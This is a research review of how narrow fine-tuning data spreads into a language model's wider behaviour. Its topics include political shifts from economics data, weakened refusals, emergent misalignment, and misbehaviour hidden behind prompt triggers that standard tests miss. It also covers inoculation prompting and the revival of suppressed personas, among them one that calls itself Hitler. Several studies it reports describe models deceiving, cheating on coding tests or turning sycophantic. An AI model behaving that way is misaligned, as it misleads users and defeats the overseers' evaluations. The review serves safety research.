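Companies often fine-tune models on question-and-answer data about business. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and answered each in three ways: leaning right, leaning left and balanced. The answers are factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and discuss only economics. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version for four passes through the data, with no other examples.

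An LLM judge then placed the models' answers on a left-right scale, on topics from criminal justice to medicine. On average across topics outside economics, the right-leaning data moved the model 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning data moved it 0.17 to the left. Answers about holiday planning and food also shifted, but answers to questions chosen to have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

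When asked which way to turn at a fork, the right-trained models even favoured right over left. They also favoured clockwise over counterclockwise but showed no preference between east and west, so this part of the effect may be little more than word association.

Graham and colleagues tested for extreme answers with eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?". The original model gave none, while the right-leaning economics model gave them 28% of the time. They also used two sets of 85 prompts, many of which push the model towards extreme views. The judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

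| Model | Prompts probing hard-right views | Prompts probing hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning model's score on the hard-left prompts nearly tripled, though one might expect it to resist them if the training had taught only an ideology. The model may have answered those prompts with right-wing extremes, become more willing to produce extreme content of any kind, or both. The second explanation would be closer to a general loss of safety training than to a change in ideology.

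The balanced dataset was meant as the control, but the models trained on it also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics writing carries a right-leaning signal relative to that model. Comparing the left-trained or right-trained models with the original therefore mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of the subject. Comparing them with each other avoids this problem because they answered the same questions. The gap between them is 0.36.

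A judge with political leanings could distort these scores, so the researchers also ran a multiple-choice version that needs no judge, and found the same pattern across topics. On OpinionsQA, an external benchmark of opinion questions, scores moved slightly in the expected directions, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. A replication on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, also found smaller shifts, of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The direction of the effect looks consistent, but its size depends heavily on the model and the questions.

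The more practical datasets may be the most worrying. Training on 62 business and finance questions, on topics such as pricing and portfolio allocation, shifted the model about three quarters as far as the original economics datasets did. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model left by 0.15. In all these cases, scores on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the shift.

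#### Tone as well as content

Graham and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 questions about food safety. One set of answers was plainly scientific, and another gave the same accurate content in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on the wellness version became more credulous about health. It also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on the plain version didn't make the model more credulous.

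But the wellness model's score also shifted by 0.27 on the control questions, which should have had nothing to do with science or credulity. The shift was 0.49 on health questions and only 0.21 on science questions. The judge was probably responding in part to the wellness tone itself. The model's weaker pushback is better evidence of a change that could hurt someone, because pushback measures whether the model corrects the user.

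### Ordinary adaptation and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data has no slant. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on ordinary instruction-following datasets such as Alpaca. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the damage was greatest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. According to *SafeTune* (2026), others have since found the same effect across families of open-weight models. Because the damage varies so much between types of harm, a single safety benchmark is an unreliable measure of it.

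Weaker refusals are a different failure from emergent misalignment. A model with weaker refusals helps when a user asks for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may suggest harm in response to an innocent question.

Models are often fine-tuned for medicine, where a lapse could be serious. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless medical exam questions, harmful requests succeeded 33% to 38% of the time on three safety benchmarks. When the same model was trained on a general instruction dataset instead, it failed to refuse 34.5% to 39.5% of harmful requests. The similar results from two very different datasets suggest that the medical content wasn't the problem. However, these are rates after training, so they don't show how much of the compliance was there before.

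Medical adaptation doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with general ones and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. MedGemma's result depended on the size of the model. Different teams built these models with different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the subject matter. It does show that knowing a model was adapted for medicine isn't enough to predict whether it became safer or less safe.

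The format of fine-tuning examples may matter more than their subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research into which harmless examples most damage a model's safety. These examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical notation.

### Side effects on accuracy

Format and other surface properties also help explain side effects on ordinary tasks. Krishna and colleagues, whose coding data improved a small Llama model's mathematics, tested each of their nine fine-tuned models on every other task. The results for one task, classifying reviews from the shopping site Flipkart as positive, negative or neutral, show that the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of its effect.

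| Training data (10,000 examples) | Accuracy on Flipkart reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 63.55% |
| Flipkart reviews | 92.65% |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.55% |
| Toxic language | 83.90% |
| Code | 70.90% |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 57.85% |
| Mathematics word problems | 46.10% |
| Amazon reviews | 39.95% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 12.10% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 5.85% |

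Amazon reviews are the closest match to Flipkart reviews, but training on them still lowered accuracy by more than 23 points. The bottom two results are far below the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random. Those two models had probably learned a habit about which labels to give and applied it to the wrong task, rather than lost the ability to tell praise from complaint.

Answer length seems to matter too. Training on the arithmetic dataset raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.64 points, less than half the gain from code. The arithmetic answers are much shorter than the worked solutions those problems need, while the coding answers are closer in length. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the model learns a typical answer length from its training data and applies it to other tasks.

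In one experiment, they raised the share of negative examples in the Flipkart training set from about 20% to 50% while keeping the task the same. Balancing the classes like this is standard advice. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews after training fell from 77.15% with the original set to 57.80% with the balanced one, while accuracy at detecting toxic language rose from 39.10% to 50.05%. Balancing removed most of the original set's benefit for film reviews, but created one for detecting toxic language. The researchers think the model may have learned to treat long reviews as negative, because Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones.

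These experiments used a pretrained model without instruction training, and a new answer format probably disrupts such a model more easily than it would a finished assistant. The test sets had at most 2,000 items each, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the swings of 20 points or more are much too large for that.

### Beneficial traits in an ordinary mixture

A small amount of good data might improve a model's behaviour in many domains, just as a small amount of bad data can worsen it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which a model is pressured to abandon a good trait, such as honesty, openness to correction or admitting uncertainty. The conversations cover health, education, law, engineering and other subjects.

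The team mixed a small fraction of this material into a realistic set of reinforcement learning tasks. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. This design is much closer to what developers do than training on narrow data alone, and it includes a matched baseline, which the companies' accounts of their own incidents lack.

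The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and mental health, among other things. If the data had made no difference, we would expect it to do better on about 26 or 27. The evaluations overlap, so they aren't 53 independent tests, but the result is still lopsided. The count doesn't measure the size of the improvements.

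Some of these gains are ordinary generalisation, such as more honesty on a public benchmark after training on honest conversations about law. Two variants of the experiment give a stronger test of side effects:

- When the trait data covered only health, the model still improved on evaluations of reward hacking, deception and general misalignment outside health.
- When the trait data left out health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations that used rubrics written by physicians.

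Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on inaccurate medical advice to test whether the beneficial-trait training protected against emergent misalignment. The beneficial-trait model became less accurate on health, but its behaviour in other domains worsened far less than the comparison model's. This time, however, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection could come from reinforcement learning in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

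OpenAI describes the trait data as a small amount but doesn't give its share of the mixture. Some of the evaluations are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison. The study is still the best evidence that a small part of a realistic mixture can change behaviour across domains.

### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and developers may have made the behaviour of later ones harder to shift through fine-tuning. To compare models fairly, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets with the same LoRA settings. Each dataset has at least 4,000 examples of bad behaviour, such as wrong financial advice or insecure code, and the fine-tuning used no other data.

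They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 prompts, leaving out any prompt on the subject of the training data. For each kind, let $r_1$ be the share of answers that show it before training and $r_2$ the share afterwards. The score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{1 - r_1},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every answer becomes bad. Dividing by $1 - r_1$ allows for the fact that some behaviours have little room to grow. For Gemma-4-31B, deceptive answers were already at 70% before training and rose by about 12 points on average, which gives a score of 0.425. Ministral-3-14B gave no answers hostile to humanity before training and gave them 46% of the time afterwards, for a score of 0.462. The two scores look alike, although one increase is nearly four times the other.

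Twelve of the 13 datasets had a control version with the same prompts but good answers. Models trained on the control versions had an average score of −0.023, against 0.233 for those trained on the versions with bad answers, so the answers caused the change, not the subject or format of the prompts.

Two of the 13 datasets directly teach behaviours the benchmark measures, namely making up facts and sycophancy. The last two columns of the table show how well each model learned these behaviours, as tested with prompts on subjects the training data didn't cover.

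| Model | Released | Average score | Made-up facts after training on them | Sycophancy after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | December 2025 | 0.565 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.306 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.236 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
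| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.197 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The two newest models have the lowest average scores, but they also barely learned the behaviours they were fine-tuned on. A model that doesn't learn to make up facts can't carry that behaviour into other domains, so the low scores aren't evidence that newer models resist emergent misalignment.

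Training changed Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy, coherence and refusal rate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Most language models combine information from different words through attention, but 48 of this model's 64 layers use a different mechanism, which the LoRA setup doesn't modify. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may therefore have changed too little of the model to affect its behaviour.

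Gemma-4-31B's results are harder to interpret. It didn't learn to make up facts or be sycophantic, yet it scored as high for deception as several older models, so something in the other datasets evidently affected it. The check on learned behaviour is also rough, because only 23 prompts remained for made-up facts and 71 for sycophancy after the researchers removed those on subjects in the training data. A model that had learned to make up facts only on the trained subjects would also score zero here, and that would be a real form of resistance. A fairer test would train every model until it showed the taught behaviour equally often on the trained subjects, then compare how far it had spread.

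The third-newest model, Ministral-3-14B, was the most susceptible. It also lost 6.7 points of accuracy on capability tests, so part of its high susceptibility score may reflect reduced competence. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so variation between seeds was not measured. The benchmark covers no model above 70 billion parameters and no closed commercial model, so it provides little evidence about the systems that most people use.

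Emergent misalignment also looked different in these models than in GPT-4o. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions. The broader benchmark showed a change that those questions missed, mostly in how often the models relied on stereotypes about social groups, where the score was 0.18.

### How far this carries over to large mixtures

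Graham and colleagues cite an argument by Minder and colleagues (2026) that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training.

As with forgetting, a change in behaviour raises the loss only if some training example covers that behaviour. A model trained only on economics answers can change how it talks about criminal justice without raising the loss. In a large mixture, other examples would tend to counteract the change. Graham and colleagues' 200 examples were also all of their training data, but would be about 0.02% of a mixture the size of Tülu 3's.

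Diluting the data weakens the effect. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and the right-leaning model kept much less. The political data in an equal mix is still thousands of times more concentrated than in a real one. Dilution may also hide a problem without removing it. Domingues and colleagues report that some remedies for emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests and misbehave only when a particular context triggers it.

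The narrow experiments are realistic for one group, the many companies that fine-tune a finished commercial model on a few hundred of their own examples through the provider's interface. Graham and colleagues designed their training to imitate this practice, so these companies should assume the results apply to them with little adjustment.

For a developer who adds 300 examples to a mixture of a million, the experiments mainly show what kinds of side effect are possible. An ablation that fine-tunes on the whole mixture with and without those examples would show how large the effects are. Outsiders could run such an ablation with Ai2's published data and weights, but they would need at least four full fine-tuning runs to account for seed variation.

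## How quantity, proportion and wording change the size of the effect

A side effect might grow steadily with the number of examples that cause it, or it might appear only once that number passes a threshold. Researchers test this by training copies of the same model on different amounts of the same data. They have varied the share of bad examples in a mixture more often than the number of bad examples.

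### How many examples does it take?

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 short question-and-answer texts, written to fit a chosen set of values. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten covered topics where the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. Human raters, who didn't know which model had produced which answer, rated the fine-tuned model's answers as fitting the values better than the original's. The improvement was greatest in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. Some of it probably came from training on any well-edited text, because a control model trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia also became less toxic, though by a smaller amount.

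Solaiman and Dennison put the minimum at about 60 examples. But they arrived at that figure by checking punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question, so it is an estimate of how many examples the model needed to learn the form of the answers. The model may have needed more or fewer to learn the values.

*LIMA* (2023) reports a very large improvement from adding 3% more fine-tuning data. A pretrained LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen single exchanges often lost the thread in longer conversations. The researchers added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on all 1,030 examples. Excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, though the test covered only ten conversations. In another test, adding as few as six examples enabled the model to write text with a complex structure, which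 it couldn't do without them.

Adding more examples of the same kind did much less. In the LIMA experiments, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve the quality of its output, as graded by ChatGPT. The plateau may not hold for every skill, since *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that models trained on the larger Alpaca dataset did consistently better in multi-turn dialogue than those trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples. Still, the 30 dialogues probably had such a large effect because the other 1,000 examples contained no dialogue.

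Llama 2's developers varied the amount of safety data while holding the rest of their data fixed. As they added safety data, the model became safer and its average helpfulness barely changed, but the model also gradually refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

There is less evidence about how many examples it takes to change current models. The narrow datasets known to have side effects range from fifty answers about workplace policy to 6,000 pieces of insecure code, but smaller sets might have worked too. Domingues and colleagues used at least 4,000 examples per dataset as a precaution against weak results caused by too little data, not because 4,000 was a measured minimum.

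The number of examples is also a crude measure of how much the model has learned from them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Training on a small dataset several times may therefore increase misalignment as much as collecting more examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. Two sets of 300 examples could therefore have very different effects.

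### What share of the mixture must they form?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment on their 44 test prompts appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it appeared only when three quarters were bad, and was mild.

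The apparent threshold is partly a result of the test, whose prompts missed an earlier change in the model. At 5% bad examples, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters was already clearly more active.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found prompts that do reveal the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. They then asked the models the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, both unchanged and with a system prompt requesting the answer as a Python string. This format is harmless but resembles the insecure training examples. They also built a dataset of recipes in which every fish dish was poisoned and every other dish was safe, and tested models trained on it with versions of the questions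 about fishing or the sea.

| Model and bad data | Share of bad data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, poisoned fish recipes | 20% | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

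Making 10% of the data good chat nearly eliminated the misalignment on ordinary prompts. With the cue, some of the effect was present at 5% insecure code and most of it at 20%. Average misalignment then rose smoothly with the share of bad data, but misalignment on single questions did not. On a question about what the model would wish for, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference between peak and trough was too large for seed variation to explain.

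A likely explanation is that general hostility raises the training loss on the good chat examples, but hostility that appears only when the prompt looks like code does not, because every code example in the mixture was bad.

This would also explain why the two teams found different patterns. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, which lowered the share of code examples that were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat, so all the code was insecure no matter how much chat they added. The share of bad examples among those with similar prompts may therefore matter more than their share of the whole mixture. Tülu 3's identity prompts are consistent with this, since they were a tiny share of the data but the only examples on their subject.

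A model may learn to limit misaligned behaviour to prompts with a trigger even when its fine-tuning data contains no benign examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen 2.5 14B was fine-tuned on bad medical advice paired with a trigger in the prompt. Without the trigger, at most 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. With the trigger, the rate fell smoothly but only slightly as benign data was added, from 22.8% with none to 18.5% at the highest amount.

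All of these experiments fine-tuned finished models on small datasets. The lowest share of bad examples with a reported result is 5%, more than 200 times the share of identity prompts in Tülu 3's training data. It is unknown whether 300 bad examples in a million would leave a similar hidden effect.

### Wording that spreads and wording that doesn't

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in datasets of bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and insecure code, changing their format but not their content. The format alone had a large effect on how much broad misalignment the data caused. Insecure code causes less emergent misalignment than bad advice, and this may be due as much to its format as to its subject.

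The most explicitly harmful examples do not appear to cause the most broad misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models trained on four datasets rated for how explicitly harmful they were. Insecure code, the least explicit, caused almost no broad misalignment. Bad medical advice caused the most, at 21.7%, followed by risky financial advice at 13.9%. Reckless advice about extreme sports, the most explicit, caused only 6.4%. The comparison is loose because the datasets also differ in subject.

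Wang and colleagues compared obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same questions, and found that training on the subtle ones caused slightly more misalignment on average. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. The result still casts some doubt on the decision by Domingues and colleagues to train on the most overt version of each dataset, which they expected to have the strongest effect. Subtle errors are also the ones a developer's reviewers are most likely to miss.

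### Inoculation prompting

A developer can sometimes limit a side effect by changing only the training prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction is absent when people use the model. Two teams described the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, though less than without the instruction. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but emergent misalignment almost disappeared. The same sentence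 also worked for two other datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the answers less surprising. Fine-tuning raises the score $z$ that the model gives to the next token in the training answer, and the size of the push on that score depends on the probability $p$ that the model already gives the token:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

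Suppose a model is fine-tuned on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Before training, it would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01, or 0.95 if told to speak Spanish. The push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about twenty times smaller. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

If this explanation is right, an instruction must describe the trait to work, and the evidence mostly supports this. A placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but did not mention the errors in the code did nothing to prevent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), also found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse than relevant ones.

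Inoculation prompting reduced all four faults it was tested on: cheating on coding tests, relying on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy about mathematics and toxic replies on Reddit. There was little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. Every training example in the coding experiment was a cheat that hard-coded the expected result, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training.

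However, small changes in wording can affect how well an instruction protects against an unwanted trait. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected well against sycophancy, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" protected much less. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted trait before training. How strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it protected, at between 0.57 and 0.90 depending on the setting. None of their instructions made the pretrained Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards, which fits the theory badly. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in the model's answers, or there may be another explanation.

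*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that instructions meant to bring out emergent misalignment often fail, perhaps because a finished model refuses requests to be evil. The developers of a well-behaved model may therefore find it hard to write a strong inoculation prompt.

#### What the instruction leaves behind

The suppressed trait can return under innocent system prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The trained model then gave misaligned answers under system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and a model trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers under the same prompts.

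They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The dataset had the 90 harmless-looking biographical answers plus 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt used the special format of those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time without inoculation, while seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. Including the inoculation instruction in the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" revived the persona in up to 90% of answers in some models and in none in others, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could revive it. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that inoculation brought it back.

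An instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can still trigger the trait, because it puts the model in a similar internal state. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts which most strongly revive a trait produce an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. The teaching-context version of the insecure code has the same weakness, although it passed the original tests. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions had an educational framing.

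Most of these tests used answers that another model had written. Companies are more likely to use inoculation during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers, and training on a model's own answers seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies. When GPT-4.1 had written the lies itself, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Prompts with harmless or opposite meanings brought out none in the model trained on its own lies. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't help. Including the reasoning behind each answer also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

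Replacing the English instruction with an invented word hasn't solved this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up "quarantine" token, but misalignment outside the training domain still rose from 0.17 to 0.37 when the prompt contained the ordinary word "quarantine", and to 0.33 when it contained "simulation".

Even so, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites findings that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that part of its benefit comes from having any fixed prompt during training. The placebo results suggest that this part is small, at least for insecure code.

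### Do early and late examples act differently?

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, trained Qwen3 models on two kinds of exercise about neuroscience papers, one after the other, in both orders, keeping the examples, number of steps and random seed the same. In one pair, the models learned definitions and critiques of research methods, and were then tested on questions that combine two pieces of evidence. Training on definitions improves performance on these questions, while training on critiques lowers it. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.55 points higher when the definitions came last, and models half and twice that size showed gaps of 8 to 10 points.

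So the last block seems to count for more, but this didn't hold in general. Siboni and Rostami predicted that the more helpful exercise should come last in four other pairs, but three showed no clear effect and one showed the opposite effect, by 5.5 points. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters because it usually shrinks towards the end of training, which weakens the effect of the last examples. When they kept it constant, the gap for the first pair grew to 15 points. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise reports that when the learning rate gradually fell, as is common, putting the target data at the end was worse than spreading it evenly through training.

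These effects on accuracy were measured in small, artificial sequences of two blocks. Developers usually shuffle the examples within a training stage, which should make order matter much less. The order of the stages matters more and leaves a lasting trace. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in six stages, and a simple classifier using the model's internal activations distinguished material from the first and last stages about 85% of the time. When the researchers mixed all the material from the start, the classifier did no better than chance.

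Early examples can also have effects that appear only after further training, so two models that behave alike now may respond differently to the same fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) varied when misaligned text appeared during pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the model's behaviour reflected the data it had seen most recently. After fine-tuning on good data, a model with heavy early exposure was about as misaligned as one with heavy exposure throughout, despite its much cleaner later pretraining data. A model that had seen the misaligned text mostly late ended up about as well-behaved as one that had seen little of it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found something similar for a useful skill. Models with and without early exposure performed alike at first, but differed substantially after another round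 of training on something else.

### Removing the bad examples or adding good ones

A developer who finds a harmful dataset can remove it and retrain, or can train the affected model further on corrective examples. Further training takes much less compute, and it works as measured by standard tests. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to suppress nearly all of the misalignment in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code.

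A model corrected with good data still differs from one that never saw the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the Python cue the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same cue. Removing the insecure code and starting again would give back that original model, because the first stage used no other fine-tuning data. The remaining difference is small, and the first-stage data was entirely bad, so a model that saw a little bad data in a large mixture may be easier to correct.

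A corrected model also becomes misaligned again easily. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after benign fine-tuning had suppressed misalignment, a few steps of training on bad data fully restored it. In its film review experiments, models relearned a sentiment faster the longer they had originally trained on it. This matters for a model that customers will fine-tune on their own data.

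No published experiment seems to compare removal with correction in a large mixture, where each has drawbacks that don't appear in the narrow experiments. Removing examples also removes anything useful the model would have learned from them, as Opus 4.8's losses on Vending-Bench suggest. Removal works only if the developer finds every example that teaches the habit, including any that an affected model wrote, such as the demonstrations mentioning goblins that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's training data.

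## Why training on a few examples changes answers elsewhere

A language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a training step on one example can change its answers to others. Some answers change a lot and others hardly at all, partly for geometric reasons that apply to any neural network and partly because of what the model had learned about speakers and questions before fine-tuning. Apart from the mathematics, the evidence comes almost entirely from training finished models only on narrow datasets.

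### Shared weights

The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Suppose training on example $i$ takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of its loss $L_i$. The output $f$ on another input $x$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla L_i.$$

The change is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. If they are perpendicular, then to first order the step does not change the output on $x$.

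A model with three weights is enough to show this. Its output is the sum of three input numbers, each multiplied by its weight, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose we want to raise the output on (1, 0, 1) by 1. Only the first and third weights affect that output, so their changes must add up to 1. The smallest such change is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Gradient descent makes this change because every step on this example moves the weights along (1, 0, 1).

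The same change raises the output on (0, 1, 1) by 0.5 and leaves the output on (0, 1, 0) unchanged. The side effect occurs because (0, 1, 1) shares a feature, the third coordinate, with (1, 0, 1).

A weight change of (1, 0, 0) would also have worked, without changing the output on (0, 1, 1). Gradient descent doesn't reach it because nothing in the training data favours it. A developer could add (0, 1, 1) to the data with its old output as the target. The smallest change that fits both examples is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which leaves the output on (0, 1, 1) unchanged but lowers the output on (0, 1, 0) by 1/3. The other examples in a large mixture can counteract a side effect in this way, but they may also move it to inputs that no example covers.

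In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for overlapping gradients in emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from a Qwen and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples matched those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example matched better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen, where chance would give 50%.

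The overlap for Qwen is small. These figures come from models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning may have created some of the overlap. The secure code is also an imperfect control, because most of its prompts differ too.

### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that some side effect is unavoidable under certain conditions. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\hat\theta$ for the fine-tuned ones. They define the spillover on a population of other inputs as half the average squared change in output:

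$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2.$$

The gradients of the original model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions in weight space, called the fine-tuning tangent space. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of output gradients on input $x$, and let $K=\mathbb{E}_x[J_x^\top J_x]$ be the average over the other inputs. There is a tangent-space overlap of $\gamma$ if, for every direction $v$ in the tangent space,

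$$v^\top K v \ \ge\ \gamma^2\|v\|^2.$$

In words, no direction that the fine-tuning examples can push the weights in leaves the other inputs alone.

For a linear model, the proof is short. Let $r_0$ be the vector of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and let $\sigma$ be the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the outputs on those examples. To remove the errors, the weights must move by some $\Delta$ of length at least $\|r_0\|/\sigma$. Gradient descent keeps $\Delta$ inside the tangent space, so the overlap condition applies to it:

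$$\text{Spill}=\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top K\Delta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

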